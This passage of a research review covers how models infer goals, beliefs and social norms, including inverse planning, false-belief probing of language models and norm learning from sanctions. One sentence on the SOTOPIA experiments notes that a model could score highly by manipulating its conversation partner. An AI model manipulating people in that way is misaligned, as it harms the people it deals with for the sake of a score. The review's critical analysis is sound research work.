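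SIMPLE also predicted movement better than two networks trained to predict paths. From five seconds of video, it forecast the next five with an average error of 3.84, compared with 7.02 and 7.08 for the networks. This suggests that knowing what agents want can greatly improve predictions, but SIMPLE had a large advantage because it used the same kind of planner and physics engine that had produced the videos, while the networks had to learn everything from a few hundred examples.

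Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, extended the approach from helping and hindering to cooperation, conflict, competition, coercion and exchange. Their model, the Social MDP, is a version of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of an agent choosing actions step by step. Each agent estimates what the other wants, including how the other wants to treat it, and its reward depends on that estimate. In an exchange, each agent gives a small weight to the other's goal, so it will help if doing so also serves its own goal.

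The team generated 72 videos of two robots moving objects on a grid and asked 12 people to rate which interaction each video showed. The model's confidence correlated with theirs at 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was highest for cooperation (0.86) and lowest for competition and coercion (0.64 each). The model named the intended interaction in 73% of cases, compared with 82% for people and 46% for an earlier inverse planner. That planner did nearly as well as the model on conflict (78% against 85%) but recognised only 20% of exchanges, compared with the model's 81%. An inverse planner is of little use for recognising a goal that its designers did not describe. Here too the researchers made the videos with the model they were testing, and 12 raters is a small sample.

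Chen and colleagues moved from animated shapes to stories about everyday life. Two people at a food truck might walk away, fetch a knife and divide a burrito, or take bites from the same one. A standard inverse planner can explain the shared bites by how much they wanted the burrito and how far away the knife was. Most observers would also infer that the two are close. The researchers therefore added a cost for discomfort, which shrinks as a relationship becomes more intimate:

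$$U(a) = w_v\, d\, g(a) - w_e\,\text{effort}(a) - w_d\,\text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

The first term is how much the pair want the outcome, $d$, multiplied by how far the action achieves it, $g(a)$. Risk is how much the action exposes each person to the other, and $I$ is intimacy on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights $w$ and the exponent $\gamma$ are fitted to the data. If $\gamma = 1$, biting the same burrito is four times as uncomfortable for strangers ($I = 0$) as for a pair with $I = 0.75$.

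The team ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants in the United States. Participants read stories, rated their beliefs about the characters, learned what the characters did, and rated those beliefs again. In some experiments they were told the characters' relationship and inferred how much the pair wanted the food, while in others they were told how much the pair wanted the food and inferred the relationship. Sharing a burrito was stronger evidence of hunger in a formal relationship, because only a strong desire would justify the awkwardness. It was weaker evidence of intimacy if the characters were starving or the knife was hard to reach.

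The model's predictions correlated with the average changes in people's ratings at 0.991 when people inferred desire, 0.987 when they inferred relationships, and 0.988 in stories about other kinds of closeness, such as sharing a bed or a secret. Variation between participants limited the highest possible correlation to about 0.997. Without the discomfort term, the model's predictions hardly changed with the relationship. With only that term, the model could infer intimacy from sharing but could not account for hunger or effort.

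These correlations are high partly because they compare averages over many people and all 16 stories in a set, which hides individual disagreement. The researchers fitted the model to 15 stories and predicted the sixteenth, which guards against overfitting. But after seeing the model's errors, they changed how it weighed alternative actions for some judgements, and the reported figures include that change. The characters are fictional, so the results show how people interpret behaviour and not whether their interpretations are right. The discomfort term also doesn't distinguish a norm against sharing food with colleagues from distaste.

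### Having a language model write the assumptions

For most of these systems, researchers had to describe the setting, the possible actions and the candidate goals by hand. Chen and colleagues avoided some of this work by using a language model to suggest what else the characters could have done and to rate each action for effort and risk. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) automates more of it with a system called LIRAS. A language model that can also process images reads the task instructions and writes code that describes how the environment works and models the agent, including what it might want and what it can see. The language model then converts the video into a sequence of positions and actions, and a separate program applies Bayes' rule to work out the agent's goals, beliefs or costs.

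Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS with human judgements on nine measures. They also tested OpenAI's o3, a larger model trained to reason step by step, and a version of LIRAS whose language model wrote the same code but then answered the questions itself. The figures are correlations with people's average judgements.

| Task and what to infer | LIRAS | LIRAS without separate inference | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
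| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut crossing terrain: rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut crossing terrain: costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Maze, each key opens one door: goals | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Maze, each door needs two keys: goals | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Maze, keys are reusable: goals | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Maze, keys open doors of another colour: goals | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
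| Maze with a helper: goals | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

Removing the separate inference step lowered the correlation on every measure, even though the language model still had its own written description of the situation. LIRAS beat o3 on six of the nine measures, though only slightly on some. Newer models may do better than o3 did in 2025.

One maze shows what the explicit model contributes. A player walks up a few steps and turns right, towards a blue key. When each key could open only one door, participants thought the player wanted gem B, since a player who wanted another gem would have fetched a closer key. When the instructions said keys were reusable, participants watching the same movements thought gems A and B were about equally likely, because the blue key would open both doors on the way to A. LIRAS changed its answer in the same way, while the other systems still favoured B.

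LIRAS works only on grids and needs a list of possible actions and explicit rules such as "people cannot walk through buildings". It also has difficulty with competing agents. The language model fills in the details of each situation, but Ying and colleagues built in the assumption that agents act sensibly on their beliefs. A predictor trained only on recordings would have to learn that assumption from them.

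## Do systems trained only to predict come to represent goals and beliefs?

A model trained only to predict behaviour might learn that people act on goals and beliefs, because this can be simpler than memorising what they do. Say the café has 20 tables, and customers who get up go to the counter, the trolley, the toilet or the exit. A model could memorise all 80 routes, or it could store the four destinations and a method for finding short paths, and infer from a customer's first few steps where she is going. The second method takes less memory, still works after the staff move the tables, and helps to predict other behaviour, since a customer who wants the toilet may ask for the key. If goals and beliefs are the simplest explanation of what people do next, training that reduces prediction errors should lead a model to represent them.

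In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this argument to language models. People seem to use some of the same brain areas to work out what others think and what they mean by their words. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that if the two tasks have that much in common, pressure to compress might lead a language model to share machinery between them too.

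However, the loss measures prediction errors, not the length of the explanation. As long as the tables stay where they are, a model that has memorised 80 routes predicts just as well as one that understands where people want to go, and a large model can easily store 80 routes. A shorter explanation helps only indirectly, when the model is short of capacity or examples. Any shortcut that works on the training data also lowers the loss, and a better method may lower it only slightly more, as tracking who saw the cleaner mop the floor did.

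So the question is empirical. A predictor represents a goal, in the relevant sense, if some part of its internal activity varies with the goal and affects its forecasts in many situations.

### Three ways to find out

Researchers can test a model on cases where a shortcut and a real grasp of goals lead to different predictions. Many of these tests borrow a method from infant research called violation of expectation. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so psychologists show them two endings to a scene and time how long they look at each. With a model, researchers measure prediction error instead. If the error is larger when a customer walks past the cake she wanted than when she takes it, the model had predicted that she would take it. Such a test can rule out particular shortcuts, but the model may be using another one that nobody thought of.

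Researchers can also look inside the model. As a neural network processes a story or a video, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a quantity off them, such as whether a character knows that someone moved his cup. In its simplest form it calculates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on new stories, the activations carry the information. But the model may not use it. The activations might merely record that the word "left" came before the word "moved", and the probe could work out the rest.

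To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether its output changes. They can push the activations in the direction that the probe found (steering), replace them with activations from a run on a different story, or set some of them to zero (ablation). They need a control, such as a push of the same size in a random direction, because almost any damage can make a model perform worse.

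### Infants, machines and moving shapes

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of many artificial agents. Its fixed weights encoded what the agents had in common, and it formed a short summary of each new agent's past behaviour to capture how that agent differed. They reported that when agents could see only part of their surroundings, ToMnet implicitly learned that agents could hold false beliefs. In a further experiment, they trained it to predict the agents' beliefs directly, so it was no longer learning from behaviour alone.

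The Baby Intuitions Benchmark compared networks in this tradition with infants. *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) reports 288 responses from 11-month-olds to silent animations of simple shapes, across six tasks. In one task, a shape goes to the same one of two objects eight times, with the object in roughly the same place each time. Then the objects swap positions. If the shape's goal is the object, it should now go to the object's new place. Infants looked longer when the shape went to the old place and the other object. Three neural networks trained on thousands of similar animations instead made larger prediction errors when the shape followed its usual object to the new place.

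Stojnic and colleagues describe the infants' understanding as comprehensive, which is too strong. They expected infants to find one ending more surprising in five of the tasks, but the infants reliably did so in only two. One was the task with the swapped objects, where the result was only just statistically significant, and the other was a task in which a shape took a needlessly long route. Still, infants and machines responded differently on the basic question of whether agents pursue objects or places.

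In *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next frame of such animations, using only examples of expected behaviour. Given pairs of videos, it chose the right ending to the swapped-objects task 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 48% for the three earlier networks. A Bayesian model with goals and planning built in reached nearly 100%.

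When a shape had to fetch a key to remove a wall, the transformer scored only 21%. It predicted that the wall would fade before the shape reached the lock. Li and colleagues think it had linked the fading to the number of frames that had passed rather than to the key. That worked in the training videos, but in the test the shape had further to travel.

They also wrote eight new tasks, four about relations between agents and four about goals and beliefs. Guessing would score 50%.

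| What the model should expect | Correct |
|---|---|
| A shape copies the movements of a companion it approached earlier | 38.6% |
| It has less reason to copy them when the same movement also leads to an object | 50.2% |
| A shape that moves by itself returns to the same object | 40.8% |
| A shape that something else pushes has no such preference | 53.5% |
| An agent that saw its object moved looks in the new place | 97.5% |
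| An agent that did not see this looks in the old place | 2.4% |
| An agent approaches one that helped it, not a bystander | 60.7% |
| An agent approaches a bystander, not one that hindered it | 58.3% |

The two scores for belief add up to almost exactly 100%. A model that always predicted agents going to the object's real location would score 100% when they saw the move and 0% when they didn't, so the transformer's near-perfect score in the first case is not evidence that it tracks what agents know. Li and colleagues add that the transformer may not have learned even the simpler fact that a wall blocks an agent's view.

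The training data may also have lacked the cases that would teach a model about goals. When people succeed, their actions match their goals, so a model can predict the actions without representing the goals. Epstein and Vondrick (2021), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, therefore trained a network on home videos of mishaps. The network learned to recognise when an action stopped going as intended, and whether the parts of a video were in the right order. The researchers then froze the network and fitted a simple decoder to name the subject, verb and object of the person's goal, or of what went wrong.

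The decoder named each of the three words correctly 36% of the time on average, compared with 30% when it used a network trained to recognise successful actions and 30% with random features. It got all three right in 3.3% of cases, compared with 2.1% and 1.4%. Training on failures therefore helped slightly. But people had labelled when each action went wrong, so the network did not learn about goals from prediction alone.

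These were small networks, and most were shown shapes on a grid. More recent tests of larger video models with the same method have focused on physics, such as whether a model expects a ball to still exist after it rolls behind a screen. Researchers disagree even about physics. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) argues that models can learn it from video, while *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that visual data may not be enough. Neither paper tests whether a model expects people to pursue goals.

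### What language models keep track of

Language models have an advantage over the networks trained on shapes, because people write about their own and others' thoughts. A novelist may write that a character believes her husband is in Paris. If a language model represents beliefs, it could have learned to do so from such descriptions rather than from predicting what people do. Most of the models in this research have also been trained to follow instructions, so they were not trained only to predict.

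The usual test of whether a model represents beliefs is a false-belief story. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out, someone moves it to a green one, and the model must say where Maxi will look. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that language models are somewhat sensitive to what characters believe, but do less well than people, and that small changes to the story can lead them to wrong answers. Researchers disagree about whether a test designed for children measures the same thing in a machine.

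In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues fitted probes to two fairly small models as the models processed such stories. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes could separately decode where the character thought the object was and where it really was, and steering the activations along the directions the probes had found changed the models' performance. The review also reports that the models' representation of reality is fairly stable, but that their representation of the character's belief can shift with changes of wording that should make no difference.

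Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out some of the steps in between. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob pours beer, then Carla pours coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds. The researchers also ran the model on a version in which Carla goes first and pours tea. They copied the activations at the end of the question from that run into the original one, one layer (a stage of the model's calculation) at a time.

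When they copied from late layers, the model answered "tea", as it would have in the other story. When they copied from the middle layers, it answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to both stories. The activations in the middle layers contained a pointer that meant roughly "the drink mentioned first", and not yet the name of a drink. In the version with tea, that pointer led to Carla's drink, but in the original it led to Bob's. The model follows the pointer and retrieves the name only in later layers. A probe might have found information about the drinks at either stage, but it could not have shown this sequence.

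Some stories also included a sentence saying whether one character could see what the other did. When Prakash and colleagues copied the activations for that sentence from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he could not, the model's answer about Bob's belief changed from "unknown" to the name of Carla's drink. So the model uses a record of who saw what. A predictor would need such a record for customers who may have missed the mopping. But the stories were very simple, and each experiment used 80 that the model already answered correctly. The text stated who could see whom, and the instructions were to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something.

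Goals and beliefs often affect behaviour only many steps later, so a predictor would have to keep information that doesn't affect the next step. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) offers some evidence that language models can do this. The models processed sequences from a hidden process. "Belief" here means a model's own estimate of the state of that process, not something it attributes to a person. When the researchers altered the part of the estimate that doesn't affect the next-token forecast, probes could still detect the change in later layers, especially when it was made in the second half of the model.

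Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether models use the same mechanisms for different tasks, as the argument from economy suggests. They gave 48 models tests of theory of mind and of pragmatics, the study of what people mean beyond their literal words. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.68). Theory of mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on general language tests did.

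Such a correlation could just mean that some models are better at everything. The researchers therefore searched 20 of the models for units (individual numbers in a model's activations) that responded differently to stories about minds than to closely matched stories that weren't about minds. In one pair, the first story is about a character with a false belief about where his keys are, and the second is about a printed bus timetable that is out of date. The researchers set these units, at most 1% of a model's total, to zero and repeated the tests. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of units whose responses differed least.

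Performance fell by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics, on the scale of the statistical analysis. These drops exceeded those in the control by only 0.06 and 0.07, so most of the damage seems to have come from removing units, regardless of which ones. The general language tests showed no clear drop, but the researchers could not establish that pragmatics performance fell more than general language performance.

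Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right because removing the units also impaired the models' ability to track ordinary objects, such as which box contains what, by a similar amount. The shared machinery may therefore be a general method for tracking what belongs with what, much like the pointers that Prakash and colleagues found. Such a method would still help with tracking beliefs, which requires keeping Bob's drink separate from Carla's. But it would not be enough for understanding why Bob, who thinks the bottle is empty, goes to the fridge.

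### Naming a state of mind without using it

According to the argument from economy, predictors learn about mental states because this improves their forecasts. A model that can name people's mental states but does not use them to forecast would be some evidence against this argument. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) tested models for this gap using real conversations in which one person counsels, comforts or tries to persuade another.

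In the first task, a model receives a conversation extract and picks the best of four descriptions of what a speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how far the speaker trusts the other person. In the second, it receives the correct descriptions but not the conversation, and picks which of four continuations fits them. Yadav and colleagues withheld the conversation so that models could not match continuations to it by topic. They tested 14 models, including the five below. The ranges cover scores on the three kinds of conversation, and guessing would score 25%.

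| Model | Naming the mental state | Choosing the continuation | Choosing when the wrong options come from other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% | 68–95% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% | 62–95% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% | 62–93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27–35% | 7–17% | 50–75% |

Most of the models chose the right continuation less often than the 25% expected from random guessing, so something about the wrong options must have led the models to choose them. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had written these options to resemble the right one closely, and Yadav and colleagues accept that it may have left traces of its style in them. When they replaced these options with extracts from unrelated conversations, scores rose sharply, probably because the models could now identify the right answer by its topic.

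A professional counsellor answered all 20 questions in a sample correctly, which suggests that the task is possible. A second expert and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 80%. But the people who checked the questions often disagreed about the continuations, and the researchers kept only 54% of those items. In the first task, laypeople scored between 24% and 32%, about the same as guessing, on questions that were easy for most models. Yadav and colleagues blame lapses of concentration over long extracts. If they are right, the scores are weak evidence of how well people understand one another, and the comparison with the models is unfair.

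Gemini 3 Pro shows that the gap is not inherent in language models. The researchers gave its written reasoning to Mistral 24B, a much weaker model, after masking references to the answer options. Mistral's score on the counselling conversations rose from 6% to 60%, whereas GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. Google has since replaced Gemini 3 Pro, and models released after the study may have closed more of the gap. Gemini 3 Pro's success is hard to credit to prediction alone, because it reasons before it answers, a skill that developers usually strengthen with further training.

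### Writing the mental states down

Engineers can make a model write down mental states instead of waiting for it to use them by itself. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fixed format. For each moment in a story, a language model records the state of the surroundings, what each character observes and does, and, where it can infer this, what each one thinks or feels. A second model then answers questions, given both the story and this record.

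They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning for seven models on five tests, and the record helped in 30 of the 35 combinations. The largest average gain was on FANToM, a test in which people join and leave a conversation and so miss parts of it. A model succeeds only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. The average success rate rose from 39% to 50%, and OpenAI's o1 rose from 42% to 62%. On HiToM, which asks what one character thinks another thinks, the average gain was about two percentage points and could have been due to chance. OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse with the record on two tests, including one where it had already scored 99.8%.

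A plain bulleted list worked about as well as computer code, so the benefit came from the record's content rather than its layout. On one test, a record written by o3-mini, a smaller model, raised o1's score from 84% to 94%, even though o3-mini did worse than o1 at answering the questions directly. All the information in the record came from the story, so the models could evidently work out who knew what, but they did not do so reliably unless it was a separate step. However, part of the gain may have come from assumptions the researchers supplied. For some tests, they told the model writing the record to assume, for example, that characters notice everything in the room they are in and nothing elsewhere.

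Zhou and colleagues also used this format to choose actions, in a method called Foresee and Act. A model playing one side of a conversation drafts a reply. A social world model, which can be the same language model or a different one, predicts the situation that would follow, including how the other person would take the reply. The first model then revises its draft. In the café, a customer about to ask a stranger to give up his table might foresee that this would offend him, and ask to share the table instead. The method predicts only one step ahead because errors would build up over longer forecasts.

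They tried it in 100 simulated conversations from SOTOPIA-hard, in which two characters have private goals. GPT-4o always played the partner, and an evaluator scored the other character from 0 to 10 on how well it achieved its goal. Scores rose for most pairings of models, by up to 18%, but stayed about the same or fell for some. Without help, GPT-4.1 scored 6.0 and Llama 4 scored 4.5, yet the two were almost equally useful as the social world model. Llama 4 did not always benefit from forecasts that helped other models.

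In a separate comparison, o1 chose the actions and o3 made the forecasts. Scores improved more when the characters' goals conflicted than when they could cooperate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the forecasts helped o1 consider what the other character wanted. The score measures only how well a character achieved its own goal, so a model that used this knowledge to manipulate the other character could score as highly as one that found a fair compromise.

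## How can a norm be told apart from a habit?

Most of the café's customers keep to the wall on their way to the counter. This may be a habit, or it may be a norm, in which case people will object when somebody breaks it. Suppose the newcomer knows that 95% of customers keep to the wall in cafés where this is a norm, and 90% in cafés where it is a habit. If a customer cuts across the room, the probability that somebody reprimands them is 0.8 where keeping to the wall is a norm and 0.02 where it is a habit. The second probability is not zero because people sometimes object for other reasons.

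| What one customer does | Probability if it is a norm | Probability if it is a habit | What this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the wall | 0.95 | 0.90 | Norm, by 1.06 to 1 |
| Cuts across and is reprimanded | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 | 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 | Norm, by 20 to 1 |
| Cuts across and nobody reacts | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098 | Habit, by about 10 to 1 |

By Bayes' rule, the newcomer multiplies the ratios for all the customers. Ten customers who keep to the wall favour the norm by only 1.7 to 1, because people would keep to the wall nearly as often out of habit. About 55 such customers in a row would provide as much evidence as one reprimand.

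If 38 out of 40 customers keep to the wall, the count alone favours a norm over a habit by about 2 to 1. If somebody reprimanded both customers who didn't, the evidence for a norm rises to about 3,100 to 1. If nobody reacted to either of them, the evidence favours a habit by 12 to 1. Where keeping to the wall is a norm, a newcomer would typically need to observe about 180 customers to reach odds of 20 to 1 by recording only their routes, but about 20 by also recording reactions.

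These figures depend heavily on how often people object for other reasons. If a bad-tempered waiter would reprimand a fifth of those who cut across even where no norm exists, a reprimand favours the norm by only 2 to 1. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the reactions are independent, but two reprimands from the same waiter may both be due to his temper. The newcomer also has to work out what the reprimand was for, since the customer may have been talking loudly on the phone as well.

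### Learning from compliance alone

Compliance is stronger evidence of a norm when breaking the norm would help people reach their goals. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses this to infer hidden limits on behaviour, called constraints, from demonstrations, which are recordings of people who respect those limits. In the simplest case, the observer already knows the people's goals and how burdensome each action is. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Scobee and Sastry (2019) and Malik and colleagues (2021) as examples of this approach.

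The calculation resembles inverse planning, except that paths that break a constraint have a probability of zero:

$$P(\text{path} \mid C) \propto \begin{cases} \exp(-\beta\,\text{cost}(\text{path})) & \text{if the path obeys } C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is a set of constraints, and $\beta$ again sets how reliably people choose the path with the lowest total penalty. Suppose crossing the taped patch takes four steps, going round it takes six, each step carries a penalty of 1, and $\beta$ is 1. A customer would go round with probability 0.12 if there were no constraint and with certainty if there were one, so each detour favours the constraint by 8.4 to 1. If the two routes were equally long, each detour would favour it by only 2 to 1. A program can compare many possible constraints this way and keep those that make the demonstrations much more probable.

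However, this compares a constraint with no constraint and leaves out the possibility of a habit. If people in the habit of going round the patch do so with probability 0.9, each detour favours a constraint over the habit by only 1.1 to 1. The strict version of the method also has a problem with real recordings, because a single customer who crosses the patch would rule out the constraint.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, also infer norms from compliance, but their method allows for occasional violations. In their simulated orchard, agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as the river beside it gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms. One forbids taking apples from someone else's territory, and another requires agents with the role of cleaner to clean the river when it is more than 30%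 dirty. A fourth agent, the learner, watches them for 300 steps while collecting apples itself. It starts by assigning a low probability to each of 68 possible norms.

The learner has a reasonably accurate model of the orchard and the other agents. For each possible norm $\nu$, it works out how the others would act if they wanted apples but counted breaking that norm as a cost. It then compares this with what they do:

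$$P_{\text{new}}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid s,\nu)\,P_{\text{old}}(\nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid s,\nu) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\nu}(s,a)\big)$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the observed action and $Q^{\nu}$ is the value of that action to an agent that follows the norm. An agent that leaves ripe apples on a neighbour's land makes the norm against taking them more probable. To keep the calculation manageable, the learner assumes that everybody knows and follows the same norms, and it judges each norm as if it were the only one.

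Within 300 steps, the learner had found 83% of the five real norms on average, while methods that don't plan with a model have needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or about four out of 13. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, that share fell to 6%. Watching for longer helped the learner find more of the real norms, but a smaller share of the norms it accepted were real.

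Some of the false norms were near-duplicates, such as the same rule with a limit of 40% dirt instead of 30%. Because the learner judged each norm separately, evidence for one version did not count against the other. Other errors came from mistaking a regularity for a rule. The river was rarely more than 55% dirty, because the cleaner kept cleaning it, so the learner never saw anyone walk about when it was dirtier than that and inferred that walking was then forbidden. The learner also missed a real norm, that farmers must pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the learner gave this norm an average probability of 0.4.

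Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of these experiments, though they note that sanctions are both evidence of a norm and a reason to comply with it. A complaint from an unpaid cleaner would have shown that the farmer had an obligation. But sanctions would not have corrected the mistake about the river, because nobody walked about while it was very dirty, so there was no chance to see whether anyone would object.

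In another experiment, all three agents were learners and there were no established norms. They watched one another, tried following possible norms, and came to agree on a set, though many of these norms served no purpose. If everyone mistakes a regularity for a norm and starts to comply, the belief can become self-fulfilling, but if norms are defined as requiring sanctions, the result would still be a shared habit.

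### Learning from public sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn what their group disapproves of by seeing what it punishes. In one game, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone can gain if the group settles on one colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green.

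Agents can zap one another with a beam, which freezes the target for 25 steps. A target zapped again soon afterwards loses 10 points and is removed from the game for a while. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, all agents receive a record of what the first agent saw and whether it fired, and not firing counts as approval.

Each agent uses these records to train a classifier that takes an image of the scene just before a possible zap and outputs the probability that the zap will happen. The training loss is cross-entropy, as in next-moment prediction. The researchers then add a motive to enforce the group's standards. An agent is rewarded for zapping when its classifier gives a probability of at least 0.5, and is penalised twice as much for zapping when the probability is lower. It also learns to avoid behaviour that gets it zapped.

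Over 20 runs, groups of these agents planted on average more than half the field with one colour. They collected more reward than groups without the classifier, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The total number of zaps did not fall, so the gain must have come from a change in when agents zapped each other. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because they happened to plant blue and punish free-riders early on. The method reinforces whatever standards a group starts to enforce, whether or not they are good.

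The classifier receives only one image, so it can recognise only violations that leave a visible trace. In the game, agents take the colour of the berry they last planted and turn grey when they eat without planting. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to finding a child with chocolate on his face after someone has taken a biscuit. Violations of many norms leave no such trace. For instance, a photograph of a customer at the counter does not show whether she waited in the queue.

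Zaps are also ambiguous, because agents use them to drive off competitors for berries. The researchers suspect that the classifier first learned a pattern as simple as "zap an agent if it might compete with you over a visible berry". A café newcomer who counted every shove as a sanction could likewise mistake competition for punishment. Counting silence as approval could miss the disapproval of customers who are too shy to object to queue-jumping.

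They also tested changes to the design in a second game, in which agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did worse than agents with the full public record, but better than agents with no classifier. In the main experiments, the researchers stopped training the classifier partway through. When they let it continue, the group's rewards rose early and then fell, possibly because punishment had made violations so rare that the classifier stopped receiving examples and could no longer recognise them. The researchers could not confirm this, but it would be a problem for any system that keeps learning norms in a community where people mostly follow them.

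### Why arbitrary rules matter

Some norms concern things that don't matter in themselves, such as which door to leave by. These "silly rules", as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) call them, may help people learn and uphold the norms that do matter. Suppose one customer in 500 takes something from a stranger's bag, while one in 20 uses the wrong door. The newcomer then has 25 times as many chances to see how people respond to the wrong door. From those responses, the newcomer can learn what disapproval looks like in this café, who expresses it and whether anyone enforces rules at all. Regular customers also get practice in objecting. Köster and colleagues (2022) found that such arbitrary norms helped artificial agents learn to follow and enforce norms.

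But people spend effort following and enforcing such rules, and Vinitsky and colleagues caution that maintaining norms may not always be worthwhile. A newcomer may also misread the norms if customers object to the wrong door out of irritation but are too frightened to confront a thief.

Arbitrary rules are also useful for testing whether a model has learned a norm by observation. A language model that waits its turn in a simulated café may be relying on the many descriptions of queues it has already read. To prevent this, Li, Zhang and colleagues invented norms that a model could not know in advance, such as queueing in a zigzag. A model that reliably follows such a norm has probably inferred it from what it saw.

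### How people do it

People infer conventions partly from how many others follow them. Zhao, Baron and Hamlin (2016), in *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood*, found that children become more sensitive to this consensus between the ages of two and five. But recognising a convention did not always make children favour those who followed it, and in some contexts they preferred to learn from someone unconventional.

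How much consensus is enough? Charles Yang, in *A User’s Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, derives a threshold for a similar question about language, namely when a child should treat a pattern, such as adding "-ed" to form the past tense, as a general rule. A child could memorise the past tense of every verb, or learn the rule and a list of exceptions. To use the rule, she must first check that the verb is not on the list, so a long list slows down every regular verb. Yang assumes that the most common words come first in the search and that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The average search time for $N$ memorised words is then about $N/\ln N$. With a rule and $e$ exceptions, it is about

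$$\frac{e}{N}\cdot\frac{e}{\ln e} + \left(1-\frac{e}{N}\right)e$$

The first term is the time spent finding exceptions, and the second is the time spent going through the whole list before applying the rule. The two methods take about equally long when $e$ is $N/\ln N$, so the child should adopt the rule if there are at most that many exceptions. The limit is 4 exceptions among 10 words, 6 among 20 and 21 among 100. In a large sample of speech to children, Yang counted 127 irregular verbs among 1,022 used in the past tense. The limit for 1,022 verbs is 147, so "-ed" qualifies as a rule.

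In a 2026 study, Douglas Guilbeault, Spencer Caplan and Yang applied this threshold to social conventions. *The Mysterious Process of Human Learning That Machines Can’t Copy* (Levitt, 2026) describes their experiments, including a game in which groups of 24, 48 or 96 people had to name a pictured face without conferring. Players earned rewards for matching one another, and took 20 to 30 rounds to agree. *Tipping Point Supplementary Materials* (Centola, 2018) describes a version in which players saw their partner's answer after each round, gaining 10 cents for a match and losing 10 cents for a mismatch.

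The researchers compared several models of how players chose names. According to Penn Today's *The math of fitting in*, the main alternatives to the threshold model were imitation, in which a player copies her latest partner, and optimisation, in which she chooses the most frequent name. In the threshold model, she varies her choices until one name has few enough exceptions, then sticks with it. If she remembers ten answers, for example, she commits once six of them agree. This model fitted the players' choices best, and it also did best in a second game, in which people had to predict whether someone would choose red or blue despite misleading signals.

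The threshold describes when people treat a pattern as a rule, but it can't distinguish a norm from a habit. Of 20 customers, about 19 would keep to the wall if it were a norm and 18 if it were a habit, and both numbers are well above the 14 that the formula requires. In the naming game, a player who chose the wrong name lost money, but nobody blamed her. The game therefore tests how people learn to coordinate without the disapproval that upholds a norm. According to Neuroscience News' *Mathematical Rule for How Social Norms Click*, the researchers leave the influence of identity, status and power to future work. It's also unclear what the formula should count in a café. In language, Yang counts each different word once, however often people use it, but a regular's 50 visits could count as one case or 50.

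Simulated agents can copy this kind of learning, although the title of Levitt's article suggests that machines cannot. The threshold is a one-line calculation, and when the researchers ran it in simulated agents, those agents learned conventions more accurately than agents that imitated or optimised.

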